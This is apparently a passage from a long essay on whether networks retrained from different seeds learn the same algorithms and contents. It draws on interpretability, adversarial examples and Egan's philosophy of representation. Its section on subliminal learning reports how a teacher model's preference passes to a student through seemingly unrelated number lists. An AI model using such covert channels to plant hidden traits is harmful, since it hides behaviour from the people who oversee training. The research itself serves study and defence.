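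*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets a standard of this kind. It requires a faithful explanation to match a network's intermediate activations at every layer as well as its outputs, and it argues that the ideal such explanation is unique. Both readings of C fail this standard. The first gives (0, 0) for both 00 and 11, and the second gives (1, 1) for both 01 and 10, but C's hidden states differ between the two inputs in each pair. A plainer description meets the standard: the first two units copy the inputs, the third detects when both are on, and the output unit subtracts. This description is complete, but it adds little to what the weights already show. A strict enough standard may give a single explanation, but at the expense of the simplification that made people want an algorithm.

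It is also unclear how much of this applies to large models. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are toy models, but they reasonably ask anyone who expects the problem to disappear with size to explain why.

### Sameness at different levels

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the algorithm it uses, and the physical process that carries out the algorithm. Modular addition shows that one can also describe the algorithm in more or less detail.

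| Two networks | What they share | How they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Clocks with $k=1$ and $k=3$ | Answers and procedure | Frequency, distances between numbers, ranking of wrong answers |
| Clock and pizza with $k=1$ | Answers, frequency, ranking of wrong answers | How they combine the points, how certain they are about each pair |
| A and B | Answers to the four inputs | Hidden features and the steps that use them |

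The right level of description depends on what one wants to explain. All the networks answer 6 to 2+4 because they add modulo 7, whatever their frequency or procedure. Explaining why one network's second choice is 5 and another's is 4 requires knowing their frequencies. Explaining why a network answers 3+3 with more confidence than 1+5 requires knowing that it averages points instead of adding angles.

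If a single network can have several correct descriptions, it is also unclear what it means for two networks to have the same algorithm. If they do whenever one description fits both, then C has the same algorithm as A and as B, even though A and B have different algorithms. Retrained networks may therefore not fall into separate classes, each with its own algorithm. McCracken and colleagues' template is one description that fits a great many networks, but a more detailed description can still distinguish them.

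## How consistent behaviour is across seeds

Retrained networks can be consistent in their accuracy, their answers to individual test items, their responses to unfamiliar inputs, or their mistakes.

Suppose two classifiers each get 95 of 100 pictures right. If they fail on the same five pictures and give the same wrong answers, they never disagree. If they fail on the same five but give different wrong answers, they disagree on five. If they fail on ten different pictures, they disagree on all ten, because one is right and the other wrong each time. Two classifiers with 95% accuracy can therefore disagree on anywhere from 0% to 10% of the pictures.

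### Lucky seeds

Jordan measured how much accuracy depends on the seed by training a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 for each of several training lengths. After 64 epochs, the average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 percentage points apart. To test whether the best runs were really better, he split the 10,000 test pictures into two halves. The top quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the best run on the first half was no better than average on the second. Runs that excelled on one half tended to excel on the other only when training was short.

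A run's errors on different pictures are almost independent. For example, 36.2% of the runs classified one difficult picture correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were unrelated, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. A test score therefore behaves like the number of heads from tossing 10,000 biased coins, one per picture. That would give a standard deviation of 0.145 points between runs, and the actual figure was 0.149. After removing this chance variation, Jordan estimated that the runs' accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar pictures would have a standard deviation of 0.033 points.

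Retrained classifiers of this kind are thus almost equally good. The share of test pictures on which two of them disagree, about 5% for Jordan's networks, is close to their error rate. Jiang and colleagues explained this near-equality in 2021 by a property called calibration. Suppose there are two classes, and take all the pictures that a share $q$ of runs put in the first class. The runs are calibrated if a share $q$ of those pictures really belongs there. Two runs then disagree on such a picture with probability $2q(1-q)$. The chance that a single run is wrong is

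$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$$

so the two rates are equal. Two calibrated classifiers with 95% accuracy would disagree on about 5% of the pictures, halfway between the two extremes.

Calibration also determines how much test scores vary across seeds. The result on each picture has a variance of $q(1-q)$, which is half the picture's error rate. If errors on different pictures are independent and the average error rate is $\text{err}$, the variance of the score on $n$ pictures is therefore about $\text{err}/2n$. With 5% errors and 10,000 pictures, the standard deviation is 0.16 points. Jordan tested the formula on 511 ways of dividing CIFAR-10's ten classes into two groups, and it fitted almost perfectly.

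### A common path through training

Jialin Mao, Pratik Chaudhari, James Sethna and colleagues found a different kind of agreement by following networks' predictions throughout training. They represented each network by the probabilities it gives to every class for every picture, which together define a point in a space with a huge number of dimensions. Training moves this point from "ignorance", where the predictions carry no information about the labels, towards "truth", where the network classifies every picture correctly. According to Penn Engineering's *The Hidden Geometry of Learning* (2024), the team trained hundreds of thousands of networks of many designs and sizes, and their paths lay close together on a surface with only about three to five dimensions.

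Chaudhari takes this as evidence that the details of a network's design matter less than people think, and believes that the networks find the same relevant features. The claim about design is reasonable for the order in which networks learn to classify pictures. The claim about features can't be established from outputs alone, because networks with different hidden features can give the same answers. A few dimensions can capture the overall course of learning but leave out which difficult pictures a particular run gets wrong. Capturing the nearly independent errors that Jordan reports would take about as many dimensions as there are difficult pictures.

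### Unfamiliar inputs

Models that perform similarly on a standard test can behave differently on other inputs. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) further trained 100 copies of the pre-trained language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Only the starting weights of the new output layer and the order of the examples varied. All the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test.

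The researchers then used sentence pairs that share their words but where the second sentence does not follow from the first. For instance, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. A model that relies on shared words and one that uses grammar can do equally well on the standard test, because it contains few cases where the two strategies give different answers.

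D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. The training data and the usual test do not determine which of many equally good predictors a run will find. Among 50 ImageNet classifiers with different seeds, accuracy on the usual test was about 76%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated pictures, accuracy was about 20%, with a standard deviation of more than 2 points. The researchers found the same problem in networks that detect diabetic eye disease, whose accuracy varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data.

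Scores on a small or difficult test vary more by chance alone, but Jordan's method removes that part of the variation. He trained 1,000 ImageNet classifiers and estimated the standard deviation of their true accuracy as 0.034 percentage points for ordinary photographs and 0.257 for sketches of the same kinds of object. The seed therefore makes some networks better than others at recognising sketches, but the difference is modest and much smaller than the one McCoy and colleagues found on sentences chosen to expose a particular shortcut.

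Seeds can also matter on familiar data when training is unstable. Jordan trained two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 points for the larger one, so picking the run with the best score would achieve little for the smaller model but would help for the larger one.

### Language models trained from the beginning

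McCoy and colleagues' runs all started from the same pre-trained BERT, so their results don't show what happens when pre-training varies too. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared ten training runs at each of five sizes of language model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs differed in both their initialisation and how the training text was divided into batches.

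They measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance. If two models agree on a share $p_o$ of the questions and would agree on a share $p_e$ by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. At the end of training, kappa was around 0.5. If the four options are chosen equally often, this corresponds to the same answer on about 62.5% of the questions. Accuracy at each model size was still similar across seeds, except in two of the runs with 410 million parameters, where the loss had spiked during training.

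Agreement peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000 of 143,000, when the models were just starting to give non-random answers, and fell to 0.5 by about step 10,000. Van der Wal and colleagues cite evidence that language models first rely on how common each word is and only later on context. That probably explains the peak, since word frequencies are much the same whatever the seed. High agreement between two models therefore doesn't mean they have learned the task well.

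These models are small, and the larger ones might agree more simply because they get more questions right. Fehlauer and colleagues did find that only their larger models became more alike again late in training.

It is also difficult to make two runs differ in only one respect. The PolyPythias collection includes models that were supposed to have different initial weights but the same data order. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, inspected the saved weights and found that they differed at step 0, as independent random draws should, but by step 1 exactly matched those of the original model. Some information from the discarded initial weights had apparently survived in the optimiser, which keeps running averages of past gradients. By the end of training, this small disturbance had moved the models about as far from the original as changing the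 data order did. The models meant to vary in both initialisation and data order did start from different weights, so the agreement figures are not affected.

### Mistakes that carry over between seeds

Jordan's classifiers made mostly unrelated errors on ordinary pictures, but a picture deliberately altered to fool one network often fools others too. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that these adversarial examples also fooled some networks with different initial weights, numbers of layers or training examples.

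Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) describe a simple way to make adversarial examples in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. One calculates how the loss would change with each pixel of a picture $x$, then moves every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x \ell)$$

In one experiment, researchers trained twelve networks on handwritten digits with different seeds and combined their predictions. The group misclassified 91.1% of the digits when the images were altered to fool all twelve networks, and 87.9% when they were altered to fool only one. If each network had its own weaknesses, the other eleven should have outvoted the one that was targeted. The alterations were quite large, at a quarter of a pixel's full range, so the error rate would probably be lower for changes that people can't see.

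Two networks need only a weak resemblance for this to happen, because the effect of an alteration adds up over thousands of pixels. Suppose two classifiers each compute a weighted sum of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 picture. Their weights are all the same size, but the signs agree for only 60% of the pixels. An alteration aimed at the first classifier then pushes the second in the same direction on 60% of the pixels and in the opposite direction on 40%, which has the same net effect as about 614 pixels all pushing the same way. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel, with a typical net effect of only about 55 pixels.

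Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed an explanation for why separately trained networks resemble each other in these directions. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, they argued that pictures contain patterns that people don't notice but that help to predict the class. Any network trained on the pictures may learn to use these patterns, and an adversarial example changes them.

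To test this, they took each training picture in CIFAR-10, chose a class at random, altered the picture slightly until a trained network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. A picture that looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat", so most labels seemed wrong to a person. A new network trained from scratch on these pictures classified 63.3% of ordinary test pictures correctly, where guessing would give 10%. In a harder version, all pictures of a given class received the same wrong label, so their visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still got 43.7% right. It must have learned something from the small alterations that also holds for ordinary pictures.

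Ilyas and colleagues also found that the network designs that learned most from the relabelled pictures were fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original network. This supports their explanation of transfer, though they compared different designs rather than different seeds.

Preetum Nakkiran replied in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019) that not all adversarial examples are like this. He constructed some that fooled one network but not others trained in the same way. Training a new network on these examples, relabelled as before, taught it almost nothing about ordinary pictures. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such examples exist, so their explanation covers only the examples that transfer between seeds.

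An adversarial example that fools two networks may lead them to different wrong answers. In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) found that fooled networks often gave the same wrong answer, but that even similar networks sometimes gave different ones. They argue that networks can use the same predictive patterns differently. If so, networks trained from different seeds could learn the same patterns and still make different mistakes.

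More recent work questions how far these patterns count as features of the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that they are of little use to networks trained by other methods, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture. This weakens the claim that the patterns are generally useful, but not the explanation of why retrained classifiers, which all learn by the same method, share mistakes. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) offer a rival explanation in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*. A layer that represents more features than it has units can't keep them all at right angles, so changing one feature also changes others slightly. If similarly trained networks arrange their features in similar ways, the same alteration will cause mistakes in all of them through this interference. Their evidence comes mainly from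 artificial tasks and one type of image classifier, so it doesn't rule out Ilyas and colleagues' explanation.

Whichever explanation is right, networks trained from different seeds share a weakness to adversarial examples. Philosophers have used these examples in the dispute over what a network's contents explain.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Eric Wallace pointed out in a 2019 reply to Ilyas and colleagues that a network trained on relabelled pictures is learning from another network's mistakes. This is a form of distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network's outputs. In the relabelling experiment, the student could start from different random weights from the teacher's because the useful patterns were in the pictures. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a kind of distillation that depends much more on the starting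 weights.

In the best-known experiment in "Subliminal Learning", the teacher was a language model instructed to love owls. It generated lists of numbers, and the researchers removed anything that didn't fit a strict format. They then trained a student, a copy of the original model, on the lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before training and more than 60% afterwards. The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student were different models, except with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly share an initialisation.

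Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason why a shared starting point helps. Let teacher and student both start at $\theta_0$, and let the teacher take a small gradient step that lowers some loss $\ell_T$, which moves its parameters by $\Delta = -\eta_T\nabla\ell_T(\theta_0)$. Now show both networks any input at all. If $J$ is the matrix of slopes of the outputs with respect to the parameters, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. One gradient step to reduce the squared difference moves the student by

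$$\Delta_S = \eta\,J^\top J\Delta$$

The effect on the teacher's loss, evaluated for the student, is approximately

$$\nabla\ell_T(\theta_0)\cdot\Delta_S = -\frac{\eta}{\eta_T}\,\|J\Delta\|^2$$

which is never positive. Imitating the teacher on unrelated inputs therefore cannot make the student worse at what the teacher learned, at least for small enough steps, and it will normally make it better.

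A network with a single hidden unit shows why imitating a teacher's unrelated output can fail to improve a student with a different seed at the task. The unit computes $h = wx$, and the network has a task output equal to $h$ and an unrelated output equal to $2h$. Teacher and student start with $w = 1$, and learning the task raises the teacher's $w$ to 1.1. For $x = 1$, the teacher's unrelated output rises from 2 to 2.2. A student that imitates only this output must also raise its $w$, which improves its task output. If the student's seed had instead made its unrelated output $-2h$, that output would start at −2, and the student would have to lower $w$ to bring it closer to 2.2, which would make its task output worse.

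The argument requires only that the teacher and student start as the same network up to a reordering of hidden units, so their lists of starting weights can differ. If the student started as a reordered copy of the teacher, as A′ is of A, each gradient step would be reordered in the same way and the student would learn just as well. Two random initialisations practically never meet this condition.

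### Testing the explanation on handwritten digits

The proof covers a single small step, but real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, followed the whole process in a small digit classifier, using a set-up from Cloud and colleagues. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns the digits. The student then learns to match only the teacher's three extra outputs on pictures of random noise, so it never sees a digit or a label during this training.

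Across 100 seeds, with teacher and student always starting from the same weights, the students classified an average of 55.28% of the digits correctly, with individual runs ranging from 26.31% to 76.04%. In 78.1% of steps, the direction that improved the imitation also improved digit recognition. The two directions were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but the small overlap added up over training. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each step that helped with digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10.14%, while the student imitated the extra outputs just as well. This is strong evidence that the alignment of gradients causes the effect in this network.

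Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, extended the mathematics to several steps and compared students with different starting weights:

| Student | Digits classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Same initialisation as the teacher | 75.16% |
| Different initialisation | 9.52% |
| No imitation of the teacher | 8.37% |
| Same initialisation, only the extra outputs' own weights trained | 8.37% |
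| Same initialisation, only the earlier layers trained | 73.11% |

The last two rows show that the ability passes through the layers shared by the digit outputs and the extra outputs. The imitation worked better with random noise than with real pictures of digits. Li, Ying and colleagues attribute this to noise activating the shared layers in more varied ways, so that the student's training reaches more of the directions that matter for digits.

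### What carries the trait in language models

Li, Ying and colleagues also reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters. A student model trained on numbers from a teacher biased towards cats chose the cat in 91.1% of its answers, compared with 2.9% for a student of an unbiased teacher.

To find what the student had learned, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, calculated the average change that the instruction to love an animal makes to the teacher's activations. When they added this vector to the original model's activations, without the instruction, the model produced number lists that passed on the preference. Training on the lists shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction. Removing the shift along the vector's direction eliminated more than half of the preference.

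They explain the poor transfer between models by proposing that the vector has two effects. It makes a model talk about cats, which depends on the vector's meaning, and it makes some numbers slightly more likely, which depends on accidents of the model's weights. A student with the same weights can work back from the numbers to the vector, but another model associates its own cat vector with different numbers. To support this, they showed that such vectors reliably helped a model predict its own biased number lists, whereas OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's lists. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) adds that transfer became stronger when the teacher and student had the same random noise added to their weights, as one would expect if accidental connections carry the signal.

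The effect can also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied students trained with LoRA, a common method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. In one case, a student chose the wolf in 97.9% of its answers when the test began with the same general instructions as its training, but in only 13.0% without any instructions, compared with 8.9% for the original model. The effect vanished when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. Tang and colleagues did produce the effect by training all the weights of a smaller model, though only with plain gradient descent and not with the more usual optimiser AdamW. Calling the effect an artefact of LoRA is therefore too strong, but its size clearly depends on training details unrelated to the seed.

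### Whether a shared initialisation is necessary

In the digit classifier experiments, "initialisation" means random weights, but in the language model experiments it usually means an already trained model from which both the teacher and the student start. Two language models can share their random initial weights and still differ greatly by the time the experiment begins.

Tang and colleagues separated these cases by training many students on number lists from teachers that preferred a certain animal. They then counted the students that gave that animal a higher probability than any student of an unbiased teacher did. They used Pythia models with 160 million parameters and OLMo models with about a billion. The gains are in percentage points and cover only the students that passed this test.

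| What teacher and student share | Pythia: students that passed | Pythia: median gain | OLMo: students that passed | OLMo: median gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same trained model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Random initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Training data only | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

"Training data" means the order of the data for Pythia and the collection of texts for OLMo. In every row, far more students passed than would be expected by chance, so a shared initialisation is not necessary for transfer. Transfer is still much stronger within the same trained model. Both findings are compatible with Cloud and colleagues' proof, which shows only that a shared initialisation is sufficient.

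Sharing only the random initial weights helped transfer in Pythia but not in OLMo. Even in Pythia the benefit was limited. Tang and colleagues retrained the original model with the same initial weights, data order and version of the training code, but on different hardware. Transfer between the original and this near-copy was only about as strong as between models with different data orders. This fits the earlier evidence that tiny disturbances early in training lead to different networks, and it suggests that transfer depends on how close the two models are when the student starts to learn from the teacher.

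Some of the strongest transfer between different Pythia models came only after so much training on numbers that the student had become worse at ordinary text. Tang and colleagues therefore also tried a gentler method, in which the student learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next word. With this method, the preference passed between different models about as well as within one. But those probabilities include the ones for the animal's name, even if the name never appears in the text. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely words at each point, leaving out animal names sharply reduced the transfer. Between two Pythia models of different sizes, leaving them out removed almost all of the transfer in the direction they tested.

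## What mathematical content is

Networks trained from different random initialisations can give the same answers even though their parameters and hidden activations differ. Whether their internal states explain those answers depends partly on what the states represent. The philosopher Frances Egan holds that the states of a computing system represent mathematical objects such as numbers and vectors. In her view, these mathematical contents have a role in scientific explanation that cognitive contents such as "edge" or "cup" do not.

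Egan (2010) argued in *Computational models* that representational content is a gloss, an informal commentary on a system's computations. She opposes what she calls hyper representationalism, the view that an internal state has its content essentially and that some natural relation, such as a causal link to the thing represented, determines that content. She has since developed the idea of content as a gloss into a general account of representation, most fully in her book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025).

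### Adding numbers and finding edges

Suppose a circuit receives two voltages in turn and then settles at a third. Voltages are never exact, so 1.9 volts and 2.1 volts might both count as the same signal. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* (2020), Egan describes such a system with two functions. The realisation function $f_R$ groups physical states into types. These types are the vehicles, the states that carry content, and they have their causes and effects whether or not anyone interprets them. The interpretation function $f_I$ assigns a number to each type, for instance 2 to all signals near 2 volts. The circuit computes addition if its physical changes keep in step with sums. Whenever $p_1$ followed by $p_2$ causes $p_3$,

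$$f_I(f_R(p_3)) = f_I(f_R(p_1)) + f_I(f_R(p_2))$$

A circuit's inputs represent a function's arguments, and its outputs represent the function's values. These arguments and values are the mathematical contents, and a circuit that malfunctions can misrepresent them. Facchin's *Troubles with mathematical contents* spells out that $f_R$ can send many physical states to one type, but $f_I$ pairs types with numbers one to one. If the circuit computes addition, inputs of about 2 and 3 volts must produce an output of about 5 volts. If it computes another function $F$, the output must represent $F$ applied to the same two numbers.

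Egan's main example is David Marr's theory of early vision. Marr proposed that a filter in the visual system takes the light intensity at each point of an image, blurs the image slightly to remove noise, and computes how quickly the slope of the intensity changes. For an image $I$, the output is

$$\nabla^2 (G * I)$$

where $G * I$ replaces each value by an average of its neighbourhood, with bell-shaped weights, and $\nabla^2$ adds up the second derivatives in the two directions.

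A simple one-dimensional approximation of this, without the blurring, adds the intensities of a point's two neighbours and subtracts twice the point's own intensity. For the intensities 2, 2, 2, 8, 8, 8, the four inner points give 0, 6, −6, 0. The output changes sign between the third and fourth points, where dark meets bright.

*How to think about mental content* (Egan, 2013) argues that the filter would compute the same function if it were part of an ear, or if light behaved differently. Egan thinks such mathematical descriptions help because scientists already understand the mathematics and can recognise it elsewhere. For example, the brain may work out how to reach a cup by subtracting the hand's position from the cup's. A sailor who knows where his ship and a buried treasure are relative to his home port can use the same subtraction to find his course to the treasure.

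### Why "edge" is only a gloss

An animal's surroundings determine whether computing second derivatives helps it see. In our world, sharp changes in light that appear at several scales of blurring usually mark the boundary of an object, or a change in its surface or lighting. Egan calls such facts the ecological component. She groups them with the function, the algorithm and the vehicles as the theory proper, which she thinks is enough to explain the animal's success.

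Vision scientists also say that the filter helps build representations of edges. On Egan's account, this gloss connects the mathematics to the ability they set out to explain, helps them keep track of what the system is doing, and lets them count some of its outputs as mistakes. The gloss can also stand in for a theory that nobody has worked out yet.

To show that the gloss can change while the mechanism stays the same, Egan imagines a visual mechanism called Visua, whose states correlate with edges on Earth. On a planet where light behaves differently, the same states in an exact physical duplicate correlate with shadows. Both mechanisms compute the same function in the same way. A textbook for both planets could describe the mechanisms as representing "edgedows", a property covering both edges and shadows, but it would need an appendix for each planet to explain what edgedows have to do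 with seeing.

Even on one planet, natural facts may not determine a single content for a mental state. A frog snaps at flies, which are also food and small dark moving things. A scientist who studies how the frog lives in its environment may say that its visual state represents a fly, while one who studies how its eyes work may say that it represents a small dark moving thing. Egan thinks both are right for their own purposes.

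Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, finds this argument unpersuasive because our inability to say exactly what an animal's neurons represent does not show that they represent nothing, or that the answer depends on our interests. Orlandi also questions whether a filter in the ear would be in the same *kind* of state as one in the eye, since the same pressure gauge can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge. The first objection is fair against anyone who infers from the frog example alone that there is no fact about what the frog's neurons represent. Egan's stronger reason is that the theory proper already explains the frog's success without using the word "fly".

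### Inputs and outputs, hidden values and parameters

A trained network easily fits the definition of computing. For the exclusive-or network A, $f_R$ groups a computer's physical states into on and off, $f_I$ maps these to 1 and 0, and $F$ is exclusive-or. But "mathematical content" in such a network can refer to the arguments and values of the whole function, the values that the hidden layers compute, or the parameters.

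| | A | A′ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs for 00, 01, 10 and 11 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Hidden values for 01 and for 10 | (1, 0) and (1, 0) | (0, 1) and (0, 1) | (0, 1) and (1, 0) |
| First hidden unit's weights and bias | 1, 1, −0.5 | 1, 1, −1.5 | 1, −1, −0.5 |

If $F$ covers only the four pairs of inputs, all three networks have the same input-output content, although their hidden values and parameters differ. If $F$ covers all pairs of real numbers, A and B compute different functions, since they disagree on some of the other pairs.

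Egan's definition of computing requires only the input-output content, but explaining *how* a system computes its function also requires the content of its intermediate steps. In Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise's theory of reaching, which she discusses, the brain performs three computations in a row. It computes the hand's position from the joint angles, subtracts this from the target's position, and converts the difference into changes in joint angle. The difference is the output of the second computation and the input to the third, so it has mathematical content even though the system as a whole never outputs it.

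Hidden layers are in the same position. A's hidden layer computes a function from input pairs to hidden pairs, and its output unit computes another from hidden pairs to 0 or 1. In her 2020 paper, Egan accepts that patterns of hidden activation can be vehicles if they play a causal role and a suitable gloss gives them contents. Earlier, in *Explaining Representation*, her reply to the philosopher Mohan Matthen, she had listed parallel distributed processing networks (an older name for networks like these) among systems that have no structures one would naturally interpret as representations. The later position fits better with what she says about reaching.

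The parameters determine which function the network computes, but they are neither arguments nor values of $F$. Facchin nevertheless counts weights and biases as mathematical contents. He also includes the learning rate, though a network does not use it after training.

Whether a weight has content depends on how we describe the function. Suppose a network has a single unit that computes $y = 3x$. If its function is "multiply by 3", then $x$ is the only argument, and the weight of 3 is a feature of the mechanism. If its function is "multiply", there are two arguments, and the state that stores the weight represents 3. The second description suits a digital computer, which reads weights from memory much as it reads inputs. It suits a brain less well, because the strength of a connection in a brain is part of the machinery that transforms the signal. Egan's account permits both descriptions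 but doesn't require parameters to have contents. This matters for Facchin's argument about explanation, which relies on retrained networks having different parameters.

Larger networks can differ even in input-output content. Retrained image classifiers disagree on some pictures, so strictly speaking they compute different functions from pictures to labels. They seem to share an interpretation, on which the same output unit always stands for the probability of "cat", and to compute similar but different functions under it. Egan thinks that any physical system computes a function only under idealisation, which leaves some room to say that the classifiers all compute the correct labelling and sometimes get it wrong. But a classifier that mislabels a picture need not be malfunctioning, because it does what its parameters determine.

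### One gate, two functions

An electronic gate shows how easily an interpretation can change. Its output is high whenever at least one of its inputs is high.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | High read as 1, low as 0 | High read as 0, low as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| high | low | high | 1, 0 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 |
| low | high | high | 0, 1 → 1 | 1, 0 → 0 |
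| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The gate computes OR if high means "true", and AND if low means "true". Both readings satisfy Egan's definition. Connecting the gate to a larger circuit doesn't rule out either reading, because one can reverse the reading of every signal at once. A gate that turns high into low and low into high computes NOT on either reading, but this doesn't determine which of its states represents "true".

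Facchin gives the example of a circuit that adds numbers from 1 to 9. One can also read its states as American presidents in order of office, so that 7 plus 9 giving 16 becomes Jackson and Harrison giving Lincoln.

Such cases matter because Egan criticises other theories for failing to give determinate contents in purely natural terms. Cognitive content doesn't have to meet this standard, since it belongs to the gloss. Facchin argues that mathematical content does, because Egan puts it in the theory proper.

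He considers whether a theory of physical computation could settle what a system's states represent by determining which function the system computes. If computing requires representing, the explanation is circular. If it requires only a mapping, then every physical object computes at least some trivial function, so everything has mathematical content. If it requires a mechanism whose job is to compute, the gate can still be read as either AND or OR. Even if it were a basic fact that the gate represents AND, anyone could still use it as an OR gate, so this fact would make no difference to how it works.

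According to Shagrir's *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Egan replies in her book that deviant interpretations don't explain anything. In her view, mathematical content serves to describe the causal organisation behind an ability. This seems a good answer to the presidents example, since anyone predicting the circuit's response to Jackson and Harrison would have to add 7 and 9 anyway.

The gate is harder to dismiss because either reading can explain what a system does. Shagrir imagines connecting it to an arm with pressure sensors on the left and right of its gripping surface. If a high voltage signals contact, the gate detects contact on *either* side, and OR explains how the arm moves. If a low voltage signals contact, the same gate detects contact on *both* sides, and AND explains the movement. The gate's causal organisation is the same in each case, so something outside it must determine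 which reading explains the movement. Shagrir thinks this is cognitive content, which here is what the voltages represent about the arm. If so, and if cognitive content is only a gloss, then which function a system computes is partly a gloss too.

Shagrir also describes other answers. Some philosophers leave the interpretation function out of the theory. On their view, the gate produces a pattern of highs and lows but computes neither AND nor OR. Leaving the function out would also remove Egan's mathematical content. Others appeal to what the gate is connected to, or to the wider environment.

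Egan could plausibly appeal to the environment to settle whether the gate computes AND or OR. The correlation between high voltages and contact can belong to her ecological component, because one can state it without saying that anything represents anything. But if the environment determines which function the gate computes, it may also determine what Marr's filter computes, and Egan could no longer say that the filter computes the same function in an eye, an ear or another world. Shagrir notes that Egan has yet to give her view of these cases.

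She could also decline to choose. In a précis of *Deflating Mental Representation*, she writes that there is "little point in asking whether the structures really represent specific vectors". For her, the contents are justified only because they come with a useful description of the causes. Her book compares this to measurement. A thermometer scale assigns a number to an object's temperature, but the temperature is not a number. On this view, AND and OR are like Celsius and Fahrenheit, two ways of recording the same physical facts.

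Orlandi doubts that such a mapping deserves to be called content, since treating the system as representing numbers adds little to the explanation. Orlandi also asks why the mapping succeeds, which a realist can explain by saying that the system computes with states that really do have content. Egan could give up the word "content" without losing much, because the explanation would still rest on the causal organisation and the environment. In artificial networks, the mapping succeeds because training adjusts the parameters until the outputs fit.

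The philosopher Michael Kirchhoff wants to abandon realism about mathematical content because the mathematics of Marr's filter is an idealisation that no retina matches. Egan, in *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, answers that an idealised description can still be approximately true. Kirchhoff accepts this in his *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, but denies that it supports realism about the vehicles. His objection has less force for artificial networks because their hardware carries out the stated arithmetic, apart from rounding.

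### Giving two networks the same reading

The same reversal works on A and B. If we read every input and output the other way round, both networks compute whether the two inputs are equal. They still compute the same function, provided we read both in the same way. If we reverse how we read only one of them, they compute different functions, although neither network has changed.

Engineers avoid this problem for inputs and outputs by convention. They decide before training how to encode the pixels and which output unit stands for which class, and they use the same scheme for every seed. Hidden layers have no such convention, so anyone who says two of them have the same content has to decide which interpretations to allow.

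If we read each hidden state as a list of activations in the units' existing order, A and A′ have different hidden contents. If we can reorder the units first, their contents are the same. Allowing any one-to-one interpretation makes the comparison almost trivial. When two layers each give every test input its own point, we can interpret each state of one layer as the vector the other produces for the same input. Their contents then match perfectly, however differently the layers arrange the points.

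Some differences remain even under this permissive rule. A maps 01 and 10 to the same hidden state and B maps them to different ones, so no one-to-one interpretation can give A and B the same hidden contents. The rule compares only which inputs share a state, whereas Churchland's account also compares the distances between states. Egan's definition does not specify which interpretations to allow when we compare two systems, so it cannot by itself determine whether retrained networks share their hidden contents.

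### Whether a theory can do without the gloss

Matthen, in *Representationalism Defended*, accepts Egan's distinction between mathematical and cognitive content but thinks that natural facts can account for the mathematical kind. His example is a retinal cell that fires faster when light falls on the centre of its field and more slowly when light falls around the centre. As an edge of light moves across the field, the cell fires above, below or at its resting rate, which one can code as 1, −1 and 0. Analysing how the cell adds up excitation and inhibition explains how it computes this function. This explains the mechanism well but doesn't remove the indeterminacy, since one could just as well swap 1 and −1.

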